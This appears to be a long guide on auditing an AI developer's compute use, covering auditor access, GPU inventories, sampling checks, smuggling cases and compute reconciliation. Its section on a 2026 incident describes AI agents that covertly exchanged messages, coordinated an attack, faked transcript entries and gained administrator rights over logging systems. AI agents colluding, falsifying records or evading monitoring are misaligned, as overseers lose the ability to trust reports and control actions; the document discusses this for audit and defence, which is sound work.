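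Interviews are most useful when a claim depends on purpose. After a training pause, the allocation log lists the jobs that took over the GPUs, but an engineer can explain whether they continued the same training under another name. In October 2026, METR proposed that AI developers allow private staff interviews, according to a Reuters story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The contract should bar the operator from asking employees what they said in interviews or punishing them for it. The auditor should treat what an employee says as a lead and look for a record that supports it.

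The auditor needs the operator's signed permission to write to cloud providers and get confirmations directly from them. The auditor should ask each provider about every account that the operator or its affiliates hold, because a provider asked only about listed accounts will confirm only those. These requests won't reach providers the auditor doesn't know about, so the auditor also needs the operator's payment ledger to look for large payments to companies that rent out GPUs.

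Earlier log versions complement the deposited hashes, because the auditor can use a backup to recover the original contents of an altered entry.

The auditor should keep a list of access requests, with the date, the operator's answer and the GPU-hours affected for each. The list should include delays and partial answers, because operators seldom refuse outright. If a refusal affects enough GPU-hours, the auditor may be unable to give an opinion.

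### Three ways to provide access

| | Operator-prepared extracts | Supervised access on the premises | Secure analysis environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the data | Operator | Auditor | Operator loads it, auditor searches all of it |
| What leaves the operator | The files | Notes and agreed copies | Approved results |
| Main weakness | Omissions are invisible | Slow, and the supervisor learns what interests the auditor | The operator may load incomplete data or block a result |
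| Suitable claims | Run total | All six | All six, if the auditor first checks the data against the source systems |

Extracts take little work to produce, and they are good enough when a company wants to confirm the size of one run and has no reason to understate it. They are poor evidence that something did not happen, however large the files are.

With supervised access, the auditor works at the operator's office while an employee watches. The employee can explain odd field names and stop the auditor from copying secrets. But if the auditor spends a morning on one project, the employee knows which project's staff to warn. The auditor can reduce this problem by running the same queries on many projects and opening the records of other projects along with those of the suspicious ones.

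In a secure environment, the operator loads complete tables into an isolated system, the auditor runs its own analysis there, and only approved results leave. The parties should agree on the form of those results in advance, because totals can reveal how much compute a single project used. If the auditor exports 4.32 million GPU-hours for all safety projects and then 4.10 million for all but one, anyone who sees both totals can work out that the remaining project used 220,000. An export limited to hours by category, the unexplained remainder and a coded list of exceptions could work. The operator should be able to block a result only if the result breaks the agreed rules, since otherwise it could suppress unfavorable findings.

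For a first audit of a negative claim, it is probably best for the auditor to check the source systems and open sensitive run records on the premises, and to do the bulk arithmetic in the secure environment.

### What the operator can reasonably protect

Even if the operator uses codes and hashes in its records, the auditor will learn some of its secrets and may soon work for a competitor. The usual safeguards are to have auditors read technical details on site and to keep the audit team separate from colleagues with other clients. Anthropic's arrangement with METR works roughly this way. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. Anthropic also withholds model architecture, partly because the evaluators may work for other companies, but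 says it generally tries to share this information, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

In a compute audit, that exclusion would rule out estimating FLOP from the model's architecture, unless the operator let one named auditor see the model's size.

Customer data is easier to protect because the auditor can check most compute claims without it. Even when the claim is about a customer limit, the operator can show who owns each account without revealing any prompts or answers.

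Security is the most awkward concern because each outsider with a login gives attackers another way in. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes suitable controls: physical or device-based login keys, approved computers, a list of programs allowed to run on them, and permissions that let researchers view transcripts only from models they are authorised to access. An operator can also give auditors read-only accounts that expire, and log their queries. METR itself disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

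None of these concerns justifies withholding GPU counts or job start and end times from an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement. These records may be commercially sensitive, but compute use cannot be audited without them.

### Whether more data can replace access

An operator reluctant to grant deeper access may offer more data instead, such as a longer extract. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested such trades for audits of AI models. "Compute" in the title means the size of the auditor's own analytical model, and the experiments don't measure anyone's GPU use.

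The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the target model's internals a probe could access, how many queries it could make and how many parameters it had. For each combination, they kept the best result from a range of probe designs. If a combination with less access but more queries did as well as one with more access and fewer queries, then queries could substitute for access on that task.

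The probe had three tasks. In the first, which used 1,650 small classifiers, it estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. More queries and larger probes helped more than access did. In the second, which used 1,500 small classifiers, it had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Access was decisive, and the early hidden layers (the model's first stages of internal calculation) helped most. In the third, it had to spot lies by four large language models. Access to the first hidden layer was crucial, while more data and larger probes helped modestly. When the probes faced kinds of lie they had not trained on, more access did not always help, but larger probes did.

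The manipulation task is the closest to a compute audit, since an operator can also substitute one record for another. Its result supports the view that a longer extract can't make up for missing access to the source, but only weakly, because the hidden layers of a small classifier are very different from a scheduler's database. Goyal and colleagues mention logs and documentation only as resources that others could add to their framework.

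A researcher could run that extension fairly easily by planting undeclared jobs on a test cluster, giving some auditors extracts and others query access, varying the sample sizes, and counting how often each group found the planted jobs. The framework needs known right answers, which are available on a test cluster but not in a real audit. The results would give auditors and operators a better basis for negotiation than intuition.

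### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which were meant to work separately on a cybersecurity test, found a way to exchange messages and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face. The report on the investigation that followed, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the investigators' access in detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days.

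OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. The team could not query the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and also closed to its own researchers. The team could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly, but it could ask for datasets and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

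The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the agents' message board, with 1.2 million entries that made up over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Neither source recorded GPU use, and none of the seven questions was about how much compute the agents used. To find that out, an auditor would have needed the allocation log for the test and for any other jobs the agents started.

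On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team noted in a draft that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This set included every agent run from the period whose transcript mentioned the message board's address. A compute auditor should also request records by a fixed rule, such as "every job on these clusters between these dates", so that the operator can't leave out records it considers irrelevant.

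Wijk and colleagues also tested whether the set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action behind each one in the transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of the activity because many were incomplete.

The same test works for compute. The auditor picks 100 random GPU-hours from the inventory and looks for a job, outage or supported idle period that explains each one. If all 100 have an explanation, the unexplained share is below about 3% with 95% confidence. For the example operator, that is roughly 640,000 GPU-hours, which would rule out an unexplained run of 1.4 million GPU-hours but not one of 100,000.

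Some of the stated limits concern the integrity of the records. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the team saw no sign of redaction. But the agents had learnt to fake entries. At least 96 transcripts showed one command while the agent ran another, although the cases the team found were small and obvious tests. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had also gained administrator rights on the cluster that hosted the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, so the team couldn't rule out deletions. An operator that runs AI agents on its clusters should therefore guard against tampering by agents as well as by dishonest engineers, and make sure the agents' credentials give no access to its compute logs. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical.

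The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available, so the team estimated them and used exact times for 20 actions to check its method.

Finally, the team had far too much text to read, so it delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The team could not rule out that the model had misled it. A compute auditor can mostly avoid this problem because allocation logs are tables. Fixed queries can total their entries, and someone else can rerun the queries.

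### The agreements of late 2026

By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised outside evaluators unusually deep access. The public descriptions of these arrangements don't list allocation logs, hardware inventories or cloud bills among the records covered.

The White House accord of September is the broadest commitment and the least specific. OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An assessor could examine those controls thoroughly without knowing how many GPUs the company has.

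Anthropic announced its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes trying to provoke bad behaviour from models and testing their safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic's promise of access "comparable to an employee's" and its admission that details were "still being worked out". The evaluators are also meant to check that a company keeps its safety commitments. If one of those commitments were a share of compute, they would need compute records to check it, but Anthropic's quoted statements don't specifically promise access to those records.

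The terms with METR, announced on 15 October, are more definite. NDTV reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Clubic, Anthropic keeps details of its compute from the public as a trade secret, which does not mean it keeps them from METR. The team may well be able to see some compute records if Anthropic's risk assessors can. But employee-level access does not give METR a right to complete records, and few employees of any company can see every job on every cluster.

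OpenAI followed in November with four evaluators. It lists model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with staff among the resources it may share, depending on the evaluation. "Monitoring systems" could conceivably include GPU telemetry, but in this context it more likely means tools that watch what models do. ITPro describes the tasks:

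- Apollo Research will assess whether selected models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it discovers.

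METR's task comes closest to a compute claim. Confirming that a run is OpenAI's largest would require comparing it with all the others, which takes a complete allocation log. METR can do its alignment work without confirming the run's rank, so readers of its report shouldn't assume that METR has done so.

These arrangements continue the established practice of third-party assessment, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines as evaluations of frontier models that test claims about safety capabilities and mitigations. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. This material is useful evidence about risk, but an auditor can't use it to establish that nothing is missing. Some evaluators are careful about this difference. For example, *Clarifying METR's auditing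 role* describes METR's early work with AI companies as pilots of "informal" evaluation procedures.

In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A compute auditor could use a similar method by asking for permission to try to run a small job that never appears in the allocation log.

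### Legal powers of access

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask companies that provide general-purpose AI models for the documentation the Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. That seems broad enough to include the allocation log behind a figure for training compute. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has is insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can request access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These terms are from the 2024 text, so anyone relying on them should check the 2026 amendments.

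These powers have two gaps for a compute audit. They belong to the Commission, so a private auditor can't use them. Requests under Article 91 also go to the company that provides the model, not to a separate cloud provider that only rented out the GPUs, although an auditor would most want the cloud provider's records to check the operator's account.

US law offers less. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it defines them so narrowly that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger the duty, according to Goyal and colleagues. They also note that some federal bills would require audits of companies that develop the most advanced models, but these bills give an auditor no rights while they are pending. A duty to hire an auditor is not enough to rely on, so the auditor should check the official text of Illinois SB 315, or any other state law on AI audits,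 for a duty to produce original records, a penalty for refusing, and any mention of cloud providers. The contract has to cover whatever the law leaves out.

For most commercial audits, the contract is the only source of access. A client usually has more leverage than the auditor to obtain the listed rights, because a lender can make its loan conditional on them and a large customer can do the same with its order.

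### Who pays, and who controls publication

An auditor may be reluctant to use its rights even when the contract grants all of them. On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture arrangement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter with minimum conditions for independence. Under those conditions, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, evaluators should not be owned or governed by the leading AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings.

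These conditions allow the operator to pay the auditor a fixed fee. Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work directly, though it says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem. In a partnership announced in December 2025, the two companies set up a joint business group, planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and began developing products together. On a plain reading of the letter, Accenture does not qualify. A harsh report could put at risk a relationship worth far more than the evaluation, though that doesn't make Accenture's findings wrong.

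METR has gone further to avoid this. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluation work, though companies provide access and tokens (free use of their models). In the Hugging Face investigation, the tokens were worth about $400,000. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

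Refusing payment doesn't remove all the pressure on an evaluator, because it also needs companies to let it back in. Wijk and colleagues knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. A compute auditor that hopes for next year's contract faces similar pressure. It helps if the client or a committee of the operator's board appoints the auditor for several periods at once, for a fee that doesn't depend on the result. The auditor should also publish how much other income it gets from the operator and its main investors.

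Control over publication was a point of conflict in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Soni, in *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès*, a translated Reuters report. The terms in use vary widely:

| Arrangement | Who decides what appears |
|---|---|
| METR's risk report on several companies, early 2026 | Each company approved the release of its non-public information |
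| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic scope and terms |
| Anthropic's lowest tier of evaluators | Evaluators need approval to publish |
| Anthropic's two higher tiers | No approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which evaluators can publicly dispute |

The first row describes METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. To protect readers, the investigators stated at the top of the Hugging Face report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. A compute auditor should insist on the right to make such a statement, or to say that it can't.

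The terms of Anthropic's higher tiers are the best model for a compute audit. The operator could redact project names, site layouts and customer identities within ten working days, but not the claim, the conclusion or the list of refusals. The total number of GPUs is a harder case, because operators often regard it as secret and the compute balance starts from it. The auditor can usually leave it out of the public version of the report. A finding that no undeclared run above 1.4 million GPU-hours took place on the listed clusters doesn't reveal whether the operator has 10,000 GPUs or 100,000.

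## Counting the GPUs and the hours they could run

The auditor should count the GPUs before opening the job logs, because a GPU missing from the inventory leaves no gap in the logs. Suppose the example operator has another 1,000 GPUs in a fourth building, with their own scheduler. The records from the three listed sites still add up to 21.6 million GPU-hours, and every hour may be accurately recorded as a job, an outage or idle time. The fourth building could supply 2.16 million more, well above the 1.4 million that a training run of 10^25 FLOP needs at the 8-bit peak.

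*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a monitoring system for governments that expect sophisticated cheating. Inspectors would examine a random sample of an owner's chips for traces of a forbidden training run. The system also requires chip-producing countries to track chips through the supply chain, because an owner could otherwise buy extra chips in secret and leave them out of the reported total. A commercial auditor has no such tracking and has to rely mostly on purchase records.

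### Building the list

The list should include every GPU on which the operator or an affiliate could have run a job during the audit period. Each entry for a GPU that the operator owns or leases lists its serial number, electronic ID, location and the dates it entered and left service. Cloud customers rarely learn the serial numbers, so an entry for rented GPUs lists the account, GPU type, quantity, and start and end of the rental.

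GPUs that the operator rents out to another company stay on the operator's list, with the rented hours marked as sold, because otherwise each company can assume that the other is counting them. Reserved cloud GPUs count from the start of the reservation, even if nobody switched them on. An administrator can split one H100 into as many as seven smaller virtual GPUs, which together count as one. GPUs still in their boxes count for zero hours, but the auditor should open some of the boxes and ask why the company is storing such expensive equipment unused.

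The auditor then tests the list in both directions:

| Start from | Look for | Error this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An entry on the list | The working machine, or the cloud provider's confirmation | A GPU that doesn't exist, has left the site or appears twice |
| A purchase, lease, cloud contract or payment | The matching entry | A GPU left off the list |
| A server that the auditor picks in the data centre | The matching entry | A GPU left off the list and out of the accounts |

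An operator with 1,000 hidden GPUs could pass the first test, since all 10,000 GPUs on its list are real. An operator could also pass the second test after moving 1,000 listed GPUs to a secret site, because every purchase would still match an entry. It could then report the missing GPUs as idle while using them to train a model.

The auditor needs more than Nvidia's record of what it sold to the operator because, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, some customers buy from server builders such as Dell, or through distributors and resellers, instead of directly from Nvidia. The auditor can find the sellers in the payment ledger and ask each one for the serial numbers it shipped. Insurance schedules and loan agreements also help, because a company that understates its GPUs to an auditor still has good reason to declare them all to its insurer. A computer can compare all these serial numbers with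 the inventory in minutes, so the auditor doesn't need to sample them.

### Available GPU-hours

The auditor multiplies each group of GPUs by the hours it was in service. The example operator had the same 10,000 GPUs throughout, but many companies add and return GPUs during the period. A company with 10,000 GPUs on its list might have had:

| GPUs | Days in service | Available GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
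| 8,000 owned | All 90 | 17,280,000 |
| 1,500 leased, installed at the start of day 31 | 60 | 2,160,000 |
| 500 rented from a cloud provider, days 20 to 64 | 45 | 540,000 |
| Total | | 19,980,000 |

Multiplying 10,000 GPUs by 90 days would overstate this total by 1.62 million GPU-hours. An auditor who counted GPUs only on the first and last days would miss the cloud rental. The list therefore needs a dated entry for each addition and removal, supported by a delivery note, return receipt or invoice.

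The total includes hours when a GPU was broken. The auditor records when each GPU was broken and subtracts those hours later in the compute balance, so removing them here would subtract them twice. A GPU leaves the total only when it leaves service for good, for example when the operator returns it to the supplier.

### How many machines to check

Someone has to walk to a rack to check a physical machine, so this test usually needs a sample. If a share p of the entries is false, the chance that n random checks all miss the false ones is:

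(1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to be 0.05 or less. The number of checks is then roughly 3 divided by p:

| False entries | GPUs, for the example operator | GPU-hours over 90 days | Random checks, with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 1,080,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 216,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 21,600 | 2,995 |

The formula assumes a very large population. With only 10,000 GPUs, the last figure falls to about 2,600, because the sample is a large share of the list.

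If 1% or more of the inventory's entries were false, a sample of 299 would catch at least one of them at least 95% of the time. This is different from saying that a clean sample gives the inventory a 95% chance of being right. If one check fails, the auditor can rule out only a false share above about 1.6%. Ruling out 1% despite one failure takes about 475 checks, and the auditor should decide before starting whether to allow for a failure. The auditor should also find out why the check failed, since a mistyped serial number matters much less than an empty server.

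GPUs are also usually installed eight to a server, and an operator that faked some would probably fake whole servers. Checking 300 GPUs in 38 servers is therefore closer to 38 independent checks than to 300, and has only about a 32% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of servers. To catch 100 false GPUs, which would fill just over 12 servers, the auditor has to check about 275 of the example operator's 1,250 servers.

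Many claims don't need that much walking. A 10^25 FLOP run at the 8-bit peak would take about 650 GPUs, or 81 servers, running for the full 90 days. If the concern is that 81 listed servers are fakes and the real ones are training a model elsewhere, checking about 45 servers chosen at random is enough. The auditor should choose them after arriving, so that nobody has time to prepare the right racks.

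### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to send servers with restricted Nvidia GPUs to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their final user. Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas at that company's storage sites after the real servers had gone to China. One of the men and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas and their boxes.

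The replicas were allegedly meant to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team during an August 2025 audit and, later, US Commerce Department inspectors. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) reports an allegation that one of the manufacturer's auditors received photos and videos of the staged servers while "off-site enjoying entertainment" that the buyer had paid for. Avellar and Grunewald report that, according to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

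One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, has pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial in March 2027 (Gerut, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, 2026). Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, was still a fugitive in October (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). The details of the scheme therefore remain allegations against Liaw and Chang. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, though Singapore said in November that it was also investigating the company (Mint, *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*).

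The case also shows the risk of relying on small samples. Gerut reports that in 2024 a Super Micro board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had diverted products, although court records indicate that the alleged scheme was already under way. Even if those 11 had been chosen at random, finding no diversion among them would have been consistent with diversion in nearly a quarter of all transactions.

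If the allegations are accurate, an inspector who only checked stickers against a list could have approved a warehouse full of replicas. Inspectors therefore have to test that the machines work. Avellar and Grunewald recommend physically probing the equipment, looking for signs of tampering on the labels, and checking that the company's representatives are the people it named in advance.

The auditor can have a chosen server switched on, read the electronic IDs of its GPUs and compare them with the inventory. If the GPUs are H100s, a few minutes of matrix multiplication should then run at roughly the speed expected of that model and raise the power reading for the rack. Many recent GPUs can also prove their identity with a built-in secret key, a process called attestation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation on a running chip as confirmation.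 If possible, the auditor should test all the sites on the same day, because the operator could otherwise move the same servers from one site to the next between visits.

Inspectors should also check whether the building could run the equipment. In a separate case, Taiwanese prosecutors accuse several people of conspiring to resell servers with Nvidia's B300 GPUs illegally to China. According to United Daily News' *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭*, they allege that the buyer passed off a data centre's price quotation as a lease, and that the space it had rented could not meet the needs of the 130 servers it was buying. Nvidia's inspectors visited in September 2025 and, prosecutors say, wrongly concluded that everything was in order. A project manager at the data centre denies the charges and compares the data centre's role to a landlord's. If each server needed 14 kilowatts, all 130 would need about 1.8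 megawatts before cooling. An auditor can compare such a figure with the power allowance in the signed lease, and should get the lease from the landlord.

### Visits, video, signal delay and power

Avellar and Grunewald's paper, first published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, rates several ways to check where chips are. "High" means that a method is difficult to evade, even for a well-resourced group with links to a state. "Medium" means that a sophisticated cheat could get around it. The ratings are the two researchers' judgments, and they didn't test the methods. They rated the methods for export controls, where the main question is whether known chips have stayed in permitted places.

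| Method | IAPS rating | Best use in a compute audit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Testing machines and looking for unlisted ones | Expensive, and the operator can stage equipment |
| Remote video | Medium | Repeat checks between visits | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| Signal delay | High | Frequent location checks on all connected GPUs | Works only on GPUs the auditor knows about |
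| Facility power | Not rated | Detecting a large unlisted load | Can't identify the equipment using the power |

On-site inspection is the best of the four for a first audit, because an inspector can enter rooms that aren't on the floor plan. The Super Micro allegations suggest that its high rating depends on what the inspector does there, though they don't necessarily contradict the rating.

For video, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the auditor control the encrypted stream and give staff unpredictable instructions, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. These precautions make a prepared recording useless and a live fake harder to produce. Video is probably good enough to confirm that 45 servers the auditor tested in April are still there in June.

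Signal delay can be used to estimate a GPU's maximum distance from a server, because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known location sends the GPU a message, and the GPU signs its reply with its built-in key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives one millisecond after the message was sent, the GPU is at most about 100 kilometres away. Real networks are slower, so the estimate depends on assumptions about the route. A cheat can add delay to hide a GPU's location or, according to Avellar and Grunewald, use unusually fast private links to make it appear to be somewhere else.

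The high rating for signal delay seems generous for a compute audit. The method can't find a GPU missing from the list, can't reach an unplugged one, and may not distinguish two buildings in the same city. So far, researchers have built only a rudimentary version for H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. An auditor could use the method as an extra check if the operator already has it, but shouldn't require it.

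Power readings can reveal unlisted GPUs if there are many of them. Suppose each of the example operator's 1,250 servers can draw at most 10 kilowatts, for a total of 12.5 megawatts. If the meter for the computing equipment reads 14 megawatts, the operator has to explain at least 1.5 megawatts, enough for another 150 servers with 1,200 GPUs. The explanation may be innocent, such as storage machines on the same meter.

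A reading below the maximum proves much less. If the listed servers are drawing 7.5 megawatts, 400 hidden servers at full load would raise the total to only 11.5 megawatts. The auditor can detect them by adding up the listed servers' own power readings for the same 15 minutes and comparing the sum with the meter reading. But 100 hidden GPUs would add only about 125 kilowatts, which is hard to distinguish from the power used by fans and network equipment. Baker and colleagues propose power sensors as a check on total compute use in agreements between states, but they list suitable sensors and models of how much power each workload should use as unsolved problems. A commercial auditor can usually accept the utility's meter, since the operator would have to tamper with it to hide a large load.

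These methods mainly help an auditor examine places they already know about. Avellar and Grunewald cite nuclear inspections as a warning. The International Atomic Energy Agency at first relied heavily on inspecting facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began using a much broader range of information about each country. For a compute auditor, that broader information is mostly financial, because somebody has to pay for every GPU.

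### Compute spread over affiliates and cloud providers

An operator can keep GPUs off the list if someone else rents them. The renter could be a subsidiary, a joint venture, a research partner or a contractor who trains models on the operator's behalf. The auditor should start with a chart of the whole corporate group, check it against company registers, and search each affiliate's ledger as well as the parent's. The auditor should also ask about free cloud credits, since they may leave no payment in any ledger.

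Using several cloud providers is normal, but it makes total GPU-hours easy to understate. Suppose an operator uses 400,000 GPU-hours at each of four providers. Each provider can truthfully confirm that the operator used fewer than 500,000 there, yet the total is 1.6 million, enough for a 10^25 FLOP run at the 8-bit peak. Training one model at all four providers at once would be slow because the GPUs need very fast links to one another, but the operator could train it at one provider for three weeks, then copy the checkpoint to the next and continue there.

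Avellar and Grunewald think auditing how much compute cloud providers supply would probably require the providers to share information through a system similar to the one banks use to detect fraud. Until such a system exists, the auditor has to collect a confirmation from each provider, with the operator's permission, and add up the results.

Checkpoints can help auditors find a provider that the operator left out. Each run record includes the hash of the checkpoint that the run started from. Unless the run began from scratch or from someone else's published model, that checkpoint should match the output of an earlier recorded run. If it doesn't, some of the training probably took place on GPUs that aren't on the list. An operator could falsely record the later run as starting from scratch, so finding no mismatch is weaker evidence than finding one.

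An audit of a single company, however careful, cannot rule out compute that a friendly company bought with its own money and never connected to the operator's accounts. Governments would struggle too, because hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in circulation by 2023 and some may be impossible to locate, as Shavit points out. In his account, these untracked chips determine the smallest training run his system could reliably detect.

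The auditor can use GPU rental prices to decide how closely to search the ledgers. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 1.4 million hours for a 10^25 FLOP run at the 8-bit peak would cost $2.8 million, or about $930,000 a month over the audit period. A large AI company could pay that through an ordinary-looking consulting contract. An auditor who examines only suppliers paid more than $5 million could miss the whole run, so the cut-off should be far lower, perhaps $100,000 per supplier over the period. The operator's finance chief should also sign a list of all affiliates, sites and cloud accounts, and the auditor should publish the payment cut-off with the audit opinion.

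## Reconciling the logs and converting GPU-hours to operations

Counting the GPUs fixes the number of available GPU-hours, which the auditor then has to account for. The auditor checks the allocation log, outage records and evidence of idle time against the inventory, looking for GPU-hours that none of the three covers. This comparison may settle a claim stated in GPU-hours, but for a claim in FLOP the auditor also has to estimate how many operations the chips performed, and the result can depend on a single assumption about utilization.

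### The compute balance

The compute balance is one equation:

available GPU-hours = training + inference + research + idle + out of service + unexplained

For the example operator, in millions of GPU-hours:

21.6 = 9.0 + 8.2 + 2.2 + 1.1 + 0.6 + 0.5

"Research" here means small experiments outside the declared training runs. The first three figures come from the allocation log, sorted by the purpose listed in the run records. The idle and out-of-service figures include only hours with supporting evidence. The last figure is a remainder, so an error in any of the others changes it. The 500,000 unexplained hours are 2.3% of the total, equivalent to about 231 GPUs running for all 90 days.

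Subtracting one total from another is quick, but it can hide gaps. Take a single eight-GPU node on one day, with 192 available GPU-hours:

| Record | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training job | 06:00 to 16:00 | 80 |
| Out of service | 15:00 to 20:00 | 40 |
| Idle, with evidence | 20:00 to 24:00 | 32 |
| Sum of the records | | 152 |

Subtraction leaves 40 unexplained GPU-hours, but the period with no records, midnight to 06:00, contains 48. The total is 8 too low because the job and the outage both include the hour from 15:00 to 16:00, so those 8 GPU-hours were subtracted twice.

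The auditor should therefore build the balance GPU by GPU. Each GPU has 2,160 hours in the audit period, and each hour goes into exactly one category. If two records cover the same hour, telemetry will usually show which is right, and if it doesn't, the hour counts as unexplained. A laptop can do this for 10,000 GPUs. A negative remainder is a sure sign of double counting, but double counting can also leave a positive remainder.

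The balance also has to start from allocations, because training logs can miss most of a project. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of Swiss open models, gives about 2 million GPU-hours for its logged training segments and 9 million for the whole project's allocation. The smaller figure leaves out some training phases, post-training (refinement after the main training), evaluation, ablations (experiments that remove one component to see what it contributed) and idle reservation time. These omissions are ordinary, but an auditor with only the training logs would start with about 7 million hours unexplained.

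Developers also mix different kinds of GPU-hours in one table. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the training stages behind the released model add up to about 53,000 GPU-hours. One row is allocated cluster time, including startup and recovery, but the report doesn't describe the other rows that way. The table also excludes discarded runs and retries. It is a fair account of what went into the released model, but an auditor would have to put every row on the same basis before using the total in a compute balance.

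### Two ways to estimate FLOP

The EU's guidelines allow either of two methods for estimating operations. The hardware method multiplies GPU time by the peak rate and the utilization. The model method uses the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens. It is for dense transformers, the standard kind of language model, which use every parameter for every token.

The 6 comes from counting operations per parameter per token. The forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two. The backward pass calculates two sets of gradients, and each takes about as much work as the forward pass, which adds four. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used this reasoning to compare the training compute of early language models.

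Suppose the example operator's largest declared run trained a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 6.7 trillion tokens. The run was allocated 5.6 million GPU-hours, and the operator reports an MFU of 40%.

Model method: 6 × 200 × 10^9 × 6.7 × 10^12 ≈ 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Hardware method: 5.6 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP

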